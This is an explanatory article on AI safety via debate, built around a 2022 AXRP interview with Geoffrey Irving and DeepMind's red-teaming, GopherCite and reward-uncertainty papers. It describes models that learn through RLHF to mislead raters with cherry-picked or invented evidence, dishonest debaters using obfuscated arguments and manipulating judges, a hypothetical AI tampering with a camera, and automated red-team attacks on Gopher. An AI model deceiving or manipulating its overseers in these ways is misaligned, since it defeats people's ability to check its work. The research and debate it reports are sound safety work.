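# AXRP episode 16: Geoffrey Irving on preparing for AI safety via debate

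## Debate and the first human experiments, 2018 to 2021

On 1 July 2022 Daniel Filan's AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP) published *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, an interview with Irving, who then led the scalable alignment team at the AI company DeepMind. Filan first asked what had become of debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides who wins. Irving replied that the work was continuing and that three new papers were part of it.

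Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that let people judge AI work too complex for them to check unaided. Developers need such methods because of how they usually teach an AI system what people want.

### Learning from human ratings

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked that method out on video games and simulated robots. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score r, and the scores yield a probability that the person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2:

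P(1 over 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about a 73% chance. The system then learns by trial and error to earn higher scores from the reward model, so a person has to look at less than 1% of what it does. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

The raters had to recognize a good backflip, though nobody had to demonstrate one. When raters can't recognize a good result, the training rewards whatever looks right to them. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's debate experiments, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist based on how good the answers look to a layperson.

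Later work observed this failure directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Human approval rose by 6 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. When the model was wrong, raters accepted its answer 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0% before the training. It had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. Some of this is because the raters had only three minutes per question, but raters in commercial training are rushed too.

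### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, all three then at OpenAI, proposed to give the judge an ally: a second AI system with every reason to point out the first one's mistakes. The game runs like this:

1. Two debaters, normally two copies of one model, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
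4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each debater trains to win as often as it can.

The model plays against itself repeatedly, as Go programs do, and a reward model can replace the human judge in most of the games. After training, the debate can be skipped, and the user takes the answer from step 2. Neither debater is instructed to lie. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

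The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that could change the judge's mind, Bob wins. Bob would also win if Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska.

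This exchange leaves out nearly everything one could say about Alaska and Bali. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, rebuttals and rebuttals of rebuttals, and a debate follows one path through it. The judge can still learn something about the rest of the tree, because each debater picked its strongest line. If Bob's best objection fails, his weaker ones would presumably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur can watch two Go professionals play one game and learn which is probably better, without understanding the moves.

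Counting primes shows how quickly a debate can narrow a dispute. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20), and also gives the count for each half of that range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob chooses again, and after twenty challenges they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each step and whether that last number is prime.

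### What the complexity argument claims

Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For problems in NP, it can at least check a proposed solution quickly. PSPACE contains the problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than P or NP.

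The theoretical argument for debate replaces the human judge with a fast program H. If H answers a question q alone, it can solve problems in P, which corresponds to training a model to copy human answers. If a model proposes a solution x and H only checks it, they can solve problems in NP, which corresponds to learning from human ratings. With an opponent, the question becomes whether there is an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. The theorem is that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is some fast judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer.

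This result is very strong, but it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the rules without error. The paper calls the argument an analogy and does not predict that real models will solve all of PSPACE. Still, the argument suggests that a weak judge need not limit what a strong model can learn.

*AI safety via debate* lists many worries about how debate would work with real judges and real training. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Training might also go through cycles. If both debaters became honest, they would lose the skill of exposing lies through lack of practice, and lying would start to work again.

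### The handwritten digits

The one full experiment in the 2018 paper used programs instead of people as the judge and debaters. The judge was a small image network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two debaters saw the whole digit. One had to argue for the true label and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, four or six in all. The judge then decided which of the two labels fitted the pixels better. A search program played both sides, trying 10,000 continuations per move.

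| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change the lie | Debate, liar must commit to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar won an image if any of the nine false labels would have succeeded, so the honest player had to beat all nine. The gain is large, and much of it (about half with six pixels, more than two thirds with four) comes from making the liar commit to one label, which mattered again when people played the game. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not show the judge a gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

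This is weak evidence for debate in general, because debates in language lack two advantages the players had here. A pixel cannot be false or ambiguous, and the players could consult the judge network itself while planning their moves.

### People in place of machines

In 2018 no language model could hold a serious debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, argued that researchers didn't need to wait for one that could. They wanted to learn whether people can judge debates, and they could test that with human debaters. In these experiments, two people who know a subject debate in front of a judge who doesn't, and the experimenters, who know the right answer, check whether the honest debater wins.

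Irving and Askell thought of debate as an amplifier. A judge who will give up a prejudice once someone points it out gets better answers than they could have reached alone. With a judge who won't, the winning strategy is to feed the prejudice. There may then be a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it makes things worse, and nobody knew on which side of it people fall. (They offered the threshold as an intuition and gave reasons it could be wrong.)

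A fair test of debate is hard to build. The false answer has to be plausible, the full proof has to be too long to write out, and the judge still needs a few facts to check. The liars also have to be skilled, or honesty wins only because they lie badly. In an earlier game, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won. But a judge could also have exposed a human liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, a test that a machine might pass.

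They also tried a few debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge chose the dishonest debater because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate they let a judge ask questions throughout, a change Irving was still arguing for in 2022.

### The physics debates

Alongside the paper, OpenAI announced that it was hiring social scientists for this research. Irving also hired Beth Barnes, who ran the human experiments there in the second half of 2019. In the first version, debaters exchanged free text of up to 350 characters a turn, and crowd workers read the transcripts and voted. The workers rushed, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question, but the debates still did not work reliably.

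Barnes and colleagues stopped collecting votes and set a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but that most people get wrong. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water whether or not it contains a bubble. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one by any means the rules allowed. Whenever the dishonest debater won, the team looked for the trick and changed the rules. Barnes later told AXRP (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this.

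The dishonest debaters first tried evading awkward questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or answering with questions of their own. The new rules split the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and could object to each other's, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last and narrowest dispute.

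Somebody then had to choose which claim to pursue. The judge would only be guessing, and a liar would choose something irrelevant. In a later version of the rules, a debater gave up a small part of its score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is wins those points back on reaching it, while a liar attacking a sound argument loses them because there is no mistake to find.

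Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one iceberg debate, the liar argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. It was unclear whether "the iceberg" included the air. If it means only the ice, it does displace more water than before, but it doesn't follow that the tub overflows. If it means the ice and air together, the total displacement never rises. Each half of the argument is true under one of these meanings, and the liar could use whichever meaning suited the half under attack.

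Barnes was most pleased with the rule that fixed this, cross-examination, and credited it largely to a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument is under attack, so it can't tailor its reply. If it always answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the half that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. As with the digits, the liar has to commit to one answer. In theory, the rule also extends debate beyond PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP. People can't be copied, so the human version relied on replaying the debate from an earlier point, or on a teammate who had seen only the early rounds.

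### The argument nobody could refute

These repairs all help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is. In one debate, Barnes, playing both sides, used Bernoulli's principle to argue that one of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, since it would permit a perpetual motion machine, but could not find the faulty step.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), gave the problem a name, obfuscated arguments, and a recipe. Take a claim F that both debaters know to be false, say that the water level rises when the ice melts. The liar picks some other physical statement A that both debaters think equally likely to be true or false, and asserts two things:

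- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together the two assertions prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false, but neither debater knows which. The liar backs up each assertion with two more, built the same way around fresh coin-flip statements. That makes four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, of which 1,023 are true.

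The honest debater knows that one of the 1,024 assertions is false but not which one, so it has to guess at each of the ten forks and will reach the false assertion about once in a thousand debates. Random checks would usually fail too. Even if the judge could settle any single assertion perfectly, a hundred checks would miss the false one about nine times in ten. Checking all 1,024 would work, but debate was meant to spare the judge that work.

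The judge can't simply distrust long arguments that neither debater can survey, because honest arguments can look much the same. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions, each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded, and a mistake in any of a large number of them could invalidate the conclusion. A dishonest debater can say that such an argument has an error somewhere they can't locate, which is also what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. A physicist may sense that an approach is suspect, but that sense comes from having solved many problems and is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

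The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the false step in an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, for debaters with realistic limits, debate can reliably support only arguments that are small enough to search or that still hold despite a few errors. They believed that many important decisions rest on neither kind. Later protocols, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), are meant to recover some of what debate loses under those limits.

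The evidence for this damaging conclusion was informal. Barnes told AXRP in April 2021 that the team had not robustly shown in experiments that the trick worked. They had written a number of such arguments, reviewed them and judged that a practised liar could produce them at will. Barnes was still pessimistic, thought debate would need another method alongside it, and was by then no longer working on debate.

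## What Irving argued in the July 2022 interview

Irving told AXRP that debate was still the agenda, in a broader form than the 2018 game. The aim was now to find a protocol for people and machines to discuss problems and reach answers that people would still endorse after reflection. A protocol means the rules of the exchange, such as who speaks when and what they may cite. One candidate had two debaters and a silent judge. Other versions might let the debaters cite outside evidence, or add a more aggressive search for a model's failures.

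Irving's team had tried pieces of the full system but hadn't built all of it. Debates over many rounds were still some way off, and Irving thought most questions about whether debate would work, and in which version, were still open.

Irving was fairly confident that future models would critique themselves, which is debate in its most general sense, but much less sure what scheme the critiques should be part of. The 2018 proposal depends on a stronger claim, because a model can criticize its own answers and still mislead people unless the scheme makes lies harder to defend than to expose.

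### A judge who talks

In the 2018 game, the judge stayed silent until the verdict. Irving now thought this was obviously wrong, because judges need to ask what a debater meant and to say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood. Irving and colleagues had suggested asking for the judge's opinion partway through, but only to measure whether the debate was working, which it isn't if each new statement still swings the judge near the end.

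Filan asked which rules for human participation looked best. Irving hoped that training would mostly settle this. Suppose Alice is debating Bob honestly and thinks she has made the better case. If she waits for the verdict, she may lose because the judge misread her. If she asks for the judge's view now and learns that the judge favours Bob, she can still change her strategy. Asking improves her chances, so a debater trained to win should learn to do it without a rule. Irving wanted training to determine as many details of the protocol as possible, but accepted that people would have to choose many others.

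The argument is plausible, but it applies to liars because Bob would also like to know which of his false claims the judge has believed.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of whether judges do better when they can talk to the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, people judged debates between language models about a story that only the models could read. Some judges read a finished transcript, and others could comment or ask questions after each round. Both groups were equally accurate, which surprised the researchers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a later comparison of oversight methods, left out the interactive version because of this result.

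This was only a partial test of Irving's idea, because the debaters had not had the kind of training that could teach them that asking the judge helps. When judges got a debate wrong, the honest debater had usually caused the error by arguing weakly, often by choosing poor quotes. A judge who hasn't read the story may not know what to ask for.

### The cost of asking

Filan had two worries about this revision. One was manipulation. The other was that people's time is expensive, and a debater who can question the judge without penalty will do so constantly. Irving replied that the advantages strongly outweighed the drawbacks, but then discussed only manipulation.

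"AI safety via debate" (2018) proposed saving human time by having a reward model judge most debates. This is harder when the judge talks during the debate, because a reward model can score a finished exchange but can't give Alice a person's thoughts halfway through. Developers would need a person in every debate or a second model that imitates the judge's side of the conversation. They could also penalize debaters for each question, much as the physics debates came to penalize them for choosing which claim to pursue.

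Irving came closer to an answer later in the interview, when Filan suggested that better ratings might take raters longer. Irving said that time and quality weren't the only things one could vary. If the instructions for a task are long, a model could remind the rater of the one instruction that matters in that case, and get a better rating in the same time. That seems right, but it leaves open how much time a debate would need.

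Later theoretical work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Debate is efficient with your time*, suggests that the judge can decide a debate after reading only a small part of it. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the step's two inputs. For a computation of about a million simple logical steps, this comes to 23 bits, 20 of them for the pointer. The proof assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. The 23 bits also cover only what the judge reads, while Filan had asked about the cost of the judge's answers.

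### Manipulation

Filan's other worry was that a debater who learns a lot about the judge may use it to manipulate them. If a strong, malicious debater is harmless only because it understands people badly, Irving answered, "I don't feel that safe." Irving wanted the protocol to be safe because honest behaviour wins the game, and compared relying on the debater's ignorance to safety by obfuscation. (Security engineers similarly distrust systems that are safe only while attackers don't know how they work.) Irving wasn't certain that debate would meet this standard, and hoped to find out with early systems, before anything depended on it.

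Irving is right that a debater's ignorance is a poor safeguard, since training on many verdicts would teach it a good deal about what persuades people anyway. But giving debaters more information could still do harm, because a weak safeguard can be worth having as a backup. His reply also depends on honesty winning with real judges, which the research was supposed to test.

Irving and his colleagues were more uneasy on this point in the 2018 paper. They considered a debater that talks the judge into doing something dangerous, and proposed keeping statements short so that the opponent could expose the attempt before it succeeded. But they noted that debaters might stay honest throughout training without the game ever having had to correct a serious attack. Their good behaviour would then be little evidence that debate could survive a sudden one.

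Some later evidence supports Irving. AI judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made a single adviser with no opponent more persuasive. We would expect this if the opponent protects the judge. But the debaters also had a tool that marked which quotes came from the story, so they couldn't pass off invented ones as genuine.

A judge with predictable weaknesses is a harder case. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Juries help if jurors make different mistakes, but can amplify an error they share.

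*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) directly tested judges with mistaken beliefs. The researchers chose unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't tell the debaters what each judge believed, whereas Filan was worried about a debater who had asked the judge about their beliefs.

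### Facts at the end of an argument

A chain of argument has to end in something the judge can check, called a leaf, however good the judge is. In the prime-counting game, the leaf is whether a single number is prime. In the holiday debate, it might be how long an expedited passport takes, which most judges would have to look up. Irving told AXRP that the facts everyone knows are too few for debates on interesting questions. GopherCite, a model described in one of the three new papers, was meant to supply more facts by backing its answers with quotes from web pages.

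The need for leaves goes back to the 2018 paper, which pointed out that two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Khan and colleagues similarly noted that, without verified quotes, a dishonest debater in their experiments could have made up a different story in which its answer was correct. They expected other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data for physics.

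Irving had also learned from early language work at OpenAI that judging a summary can require information outside the article. The team had chosen summarization because the article seemed to contain everything a rater would need. But a good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, and in one dataset many of the summaries converted amounts of money into another currency. The exchange rate came from another web page, so a rater with only the article couldn't check the result.

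Irving therefore wanted a setting where people could ask whatever they liked and the model could look up what it needed. Irving thought safety research in that setting was more likely to run into the problems that would matter in practice.

### Why language

Irving worked with language models mainly because people use words to explain what they want and to discuss what they ought to want. At OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei had begun with thought experiments and toy mathematical models. Their safety methods involved people and machines talking problems through, so they eventually had to test those methods in language.

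Filan observed that much of the work seemed instead to use people's ratings to improve language models. Irving answered that aligning an AI system for any task X will require work on both language and X, so choosing language as X leaves fewer things to work on. He expected to apply the same methods to systems that also handle images, such as DeepMind's Flamingo. This is a good reason to start with language, though methods that work on text may not work elsewhere.

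### Two halves of the problem

For Irving, the main open question was how models could justify themselves to people in a way people can check. The full justification may be enormous, because a model might reach a conclusion from 100 terabytes of data, of which a person could read only a tiny part. The protocol has to find the part that matters most to whether the person would agree. The programme aimed to show that, with real people and real models, a small amount of text can be enough to tell whether a model is doing the right thing.

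Irving split this into two problems. The first is getting models to explain themselves at all, instead of ignoring the debate game and deceiving people. The second is designing the game so that it can handle complicated reasons and still work despite human mistakes and limits. Irving worked mostly on the second problem.

When Filan asked about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't see it themselves, Irving grouped it with the problem of deception. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose footage looks good to people. Some of these plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Because the AI predicted the footage correctly, it must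 in some sense know about the tampering. The obvious remedy is to train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases, and a model could learn to match those answers in two ways. It could give the answer its own information supports, or it could predict what a person watching the footage would believe and give that answer. The two methods give different answers only when the footage would fool people, which is when the question matters. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training favours the second method because it reproduces those mistakes.

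Irving thought a full solution would combine something like ELK with a protocol like debate. If only ELK were solved, a model could tell people basic things about what it was doing without deceiving them in basic ways, but it couldn't explain a complicated reason to them.

Irving's own research therefore had to assume that models would roughly try to explain themselves. Even then, an obfuscated argument could defeat an honest debater. Irving mentioned this only in passing, as an obstacle that Barnes and Christiano hadn't been sure how to overcome.

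*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 UK AISI paper that Irving co-wrote, lists more of what debate needs. The requirements include a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and some guarantee that training explores enough of the possible behaviours. Even if all of these are met and training continues during deployment, the sketch covers only low-stakes settings.

### Does this work speed up AI?

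Filan also asked whether research on better explanations and oversight was close to ordinary capabilities research, and so might make the problem worse. A method that gets powerful behaviour out of a weak human signal is useful to anyone building powerful AI. Irving mostly agreed that the worry was relevant.

Irving defended the work as differential progress. He argued that AI systems will get stronger anyway, and that the work is worthwhile if it helps people keep up with what those systems are doing and why. He didn't think solving the deception problem alone would be enough. Somebody also had to make the explanation game work, which brings capability gains.

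With this, Irving largely conceded the objection. If Irving is right that both problems need solving, somebody has to do this research eventually, but that doesn't show its net effect in 2022 was good, and Irving didn't estimate that effect. Some of the capability gain was also intended. Irving and colleagues had wanted debate to produce models about as strong as those trained without safety measures, since developers would be less likely to use a method that made their models weaker. Irving told Filan that it was fair to say the work risked speeding up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and that Irving had chosen to make this trade-off.

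## The three papers behind the interview, February and March 2022

Each of the three papers addresses a part that debate would need, using language models from DeepMind's Gopher family, but none contains a debate. The largest model had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was strong for its time, but the results are for 2022 models, which current ones have long since surpassed.

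### A model that attacks a model

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that developers can fix the failures. In 2022 people mostly did this by hand, which was expensive and missed some failures. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but users found one the company had overlooked, and Tay sent racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

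Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, gave much of the search to another language model:

1. An attacking model writes a large number of test questions.
2. The target model replies to each one.
3. A classifier, here a smaller model trained to recognise offensive replies, flags the bad ones.

Gopher was both the attacker and the target. It wrote 0.5 million different questions by continuing a list of questions one might ask someone, then answered them under instructions to act as a polite chatbot. The classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies (18,444) as offensive. Developers could use some of these failures to improve the next model. For example, one offensive joke appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data, so they could remove it before training again.

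The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward. The strongest version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Because it mostly repeated one kind of question that worked, a developer who fixes that failure learns little about the others.

There is a trade-off between how difficult the questions are, meaning how often they draw a bad reply, and how varied they are. Perez and colleagues controlled it by penalizing the attacker for drifting away from the model it started as. A weaker penalty drew more bad replies but made the questions less varied. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those that paid people had written for an earlier project. No method was best for both difficulty and variety, so it makes sense to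 run several and to keep using people, who tended to find different failures.

Filan asked whether all this depends on having a good classifier. Irving replied that it only needs one that misses few failures. People have to spend time checking false alarms, but 18,444 replies are still about 27 times fewer than half a million. If the classifier misses a failure, nobody looks at that reply. Developers can therefore set it to flag more replies, though not all of them, since that would save no work. They can also retrain it on the mistakes that people find.

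The classifier is still the method's main weakness. The 3.7% includes only what it flagged, and a lower threshold won't help much with failures it wasn't trained to detect, such as misinformation if it was trained on hate speech.

Irving saw the work as a very primitive form of the self-play in debate. The target stayed fixed, whereas both sides keep learning in debate. More importantly, an offensive reply is easy to recognise, so the experiment didn't test the kind of mistake that debate is meant to expose.

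Automated attackers still tend to settle on a few tricks. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked this loss of variety. Updating the defender delayed the loss but made no lasting difference by the 24th iteration.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a reward for variety produced more varied attacks that worked better on new kinds of failure. With some settings, though, it made training collapse, and the researchers couldn't explain why. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking how varied attacks are as well as how often they succeed, as the "invisible" result already suggested.

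### Answers that come with a quote

Few raters know how long George Washington lived, so they can't tell whether a model's answer to that question is right. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a version of Gopher called GopherCite to give the rater something to check. It handles a question like this:

1. A program sends the question to Google Search and collects the top pages.
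2. The model reads from these pages and writes many candidate answers, each with a quote. While it writes the quote, the program allows only words that match the page exactly, so the model can't invent one.
3. A reward model scores the candidates, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This step is called reranking.

The reward model was trained on 33,242 pairs of answers that paid raters had compared. The raters also marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning the quote alone was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

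Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both supported and plausible on a subset of Natural Questions, a set of mostly short factual questions. The reference answers people wrote for Natural Questions scored 83.5%. On a subset of ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), whose questions need longer explanations, GopherCite scored 67%. The subsets had only 115 and 121 questions, so either of GopherCite's scores could easily be off by six or seven points.

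Much of this came from reranking. On Natural Questions, a model trained only on good examples scored 50.4% with its first answer and 80.0% when the reward model picked the best of 64. Reinforcement learning raised the first-answer score to 60.9%, but the best-of-64 score was only 74.8%. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, as it did with the attacker's questions, so the reward model had less to choose from. On ELI5, however, the version with reinforcement learning did better. DeepMind used both quoting and reranking again in Sparrow, its dialogue agent of September 2022.

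The reward model also lets GopherCite decline to answer. If even the best candidate scores below a threshold, the user gets "I don't know". Declining about a third of the questions raised the share of good answers among the rest to 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. For 300 ELI5 questions, that works out as follows:

| | Answers given | Supported and plausible | Not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 300 | 201 | 99 |
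| Decline the 100 lowest-scoring | 200 | 160 | 40 |

The user avoids 59 bad answers and loses 41 good ones. Declining 100 questions at random would avoid only 33 bad answers and lose 67 good ones. The score is therefore useful, but many low-scoring answers are still good.

Filan worried that this training rewards convincing evidence rather than honest evidence. GopherCite writes its answer first and then picks a quote to support it, and the rater never sees the rest of the page. Irving replied that the model has the page before it answers, so people at least know which document it used. Finding out whether the quote was the real reason for the answer would require interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which Irving's team had not yet applied to GopherCite.

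Irving also said that one quote was never meant to be enough. The plan was to allow several and to let an opponent respond with its own. If GopherCite cites a study, for instance, an opponent could cite the failed attempts to replicate it. This is a good reason to combine quotes with debate, but it also means that GopherCite alone can mislead people with accurate quotes.

Menick and colleagues showed how badly this can go by testing GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% were true and informative, compared with 21.2% for Gopher without quotes. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, GopherCite answered that they burn them, and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

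Some true claims are also hard to support with a quote. Web pages repeat the slogan that Red Bull gives you wings, but hardly anyone writes that it doesn't. No short quote proves that no US president was an AI researcher, either. Debate could handle this second claim, because an opponent would win by naming such a president, and the claim can stand if the opponent fails to name one. Irving thought that supported but false answers were rare on ordinary questions, but he had no figure.

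Citations remain a weak point in much stronger systems. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports by 14 models. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was weakest and fell as the models searched more. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% on the 2025 benchmark DRBench, while the best system on the newer DRACO scored 65% for citation quality.

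### What the reward model doesn't know

Both of these methods depend on human labels, which are expensive. Gleave and Irving (2022) pointed out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Active learning aims to reduce this work by asking people only about the cases that would improve the reward model most, which requires estimating where the model lacks knowledge.

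Irving explained the difficulty to Filan with a coin toss. Before the toss, your uncertainty is aleatoric, because no knowledge you could practically get would move you from 50-50 on heads. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, you are still 50-50, but your uncertainty is epistemic, because you could learn the answer by looking. Only epistemic uncertainty is worth asking questions about. If a rater's choice between two summaries depends on their mood that day, asking them to choose teaches the reward model almost nothing.

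The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble: train several models and see where they disagree. With large models this soon becomes too expensive. Chinchilla, Gopher's successor, had 70 billion parameters. Suppose each member of the ensemble retrains only a fifth of them:

- A fifth of 70 billion is 14 billion parameters.
- At two bytes each, they take up 28 gigabytes.
- Ten such sets take up 280 gigabytes, on top of the 112 gigabytes that all ten can share.

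A single ordinary copy needs 140 gigabytes. Sharing more of the model can save memory. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter model took up about 90 gigabytes when they were separate and 9.34 gigabytes when they shared everything except their final layers.

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles on much smaller models, mainly one with 417 million parameters, trained to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. The members all began as copies of one pretrained model but differed in their final layer, which started from random values, and in the half of the data they learned from. The researchers tried several ways of choosing 4,096 comparisons to learn from, including picking those on which the members disagreed most. None did significantly better than choosing at random.

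To find out why, they replaced the human raters with a model trained on all the human data. They knew this model's exact probabilities, so they could measure how wrong the ensemble was on each comparison and check whether its members disagreed more where it was more wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, even with 42 members, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

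Yet the ensemble's predictions were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people chose it about 70% of the time. Filan asked whether this was a contradiction. It isn't, because calibration concerns the total uncertainty. Suppose the ensemble gives one summary a 70% chance in each of 200 comparisons. In 100 of them, people are split 70 to 30. In the other 100, everyone would agree, but the ensemble was trained on too little data to predict their choice reliably and picks the right summary 70 times. The summary it picks wins 70% of the time in both groups, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. But more data would improve its predictions only where people agree, and if every member of the ensemble predicts 70% in all 200 comparisons, their predictions don't show which comparisons those are.

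Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but Gleave and Irving suspected that sharing one had made the ensemble's members too alike. Irving thought this was part of the explanation, though not necessarily all of it, and called the paper "a partial negative result". It covered only one task and small models. The researchers also chose only among existing pairs of summaries, and active learning might do better if it could create new ones.

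In debate, better estimates would let the judge spend time on the questions that matter most. Irving also wanted deployed systems to check constantly whether they were confident in an answer, and to decline to answer if they weren't. GopherCite did this with an ordinary reward score. That is enough if the only choice is whether to answer now, but a system that can gather more information before answering must also estimate whether doing so would help.

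Later work supports the suspicion about shared training. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models together before letting them continue separately. They estimate that models separated halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models, and that models separated with a tenth of the training left disagree about 82% less. The study used models that predict text, not reward models, but the members of Gleave and Irving's ensemble had shared all of their pretraining.

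Active learning has nevertheless started to reduce the number of labels needed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat other ways of collecting data with as little as a sixth of the labels, although its ensemble members shared one frozen model. It could choose each pair from the answers of 30 models, and its best methods looked for pairs with a large gap in quality rather than simply the most uncertain ones. A language model supplied the labels, so the saving with human raters may differ. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000, but it changed other parts of the training too.

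*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models and found that none was consistently best. The model's size and prior training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the underlying model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained to predict human preferences.

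## Sparrow and the tests of debate, September 2022 to 2026

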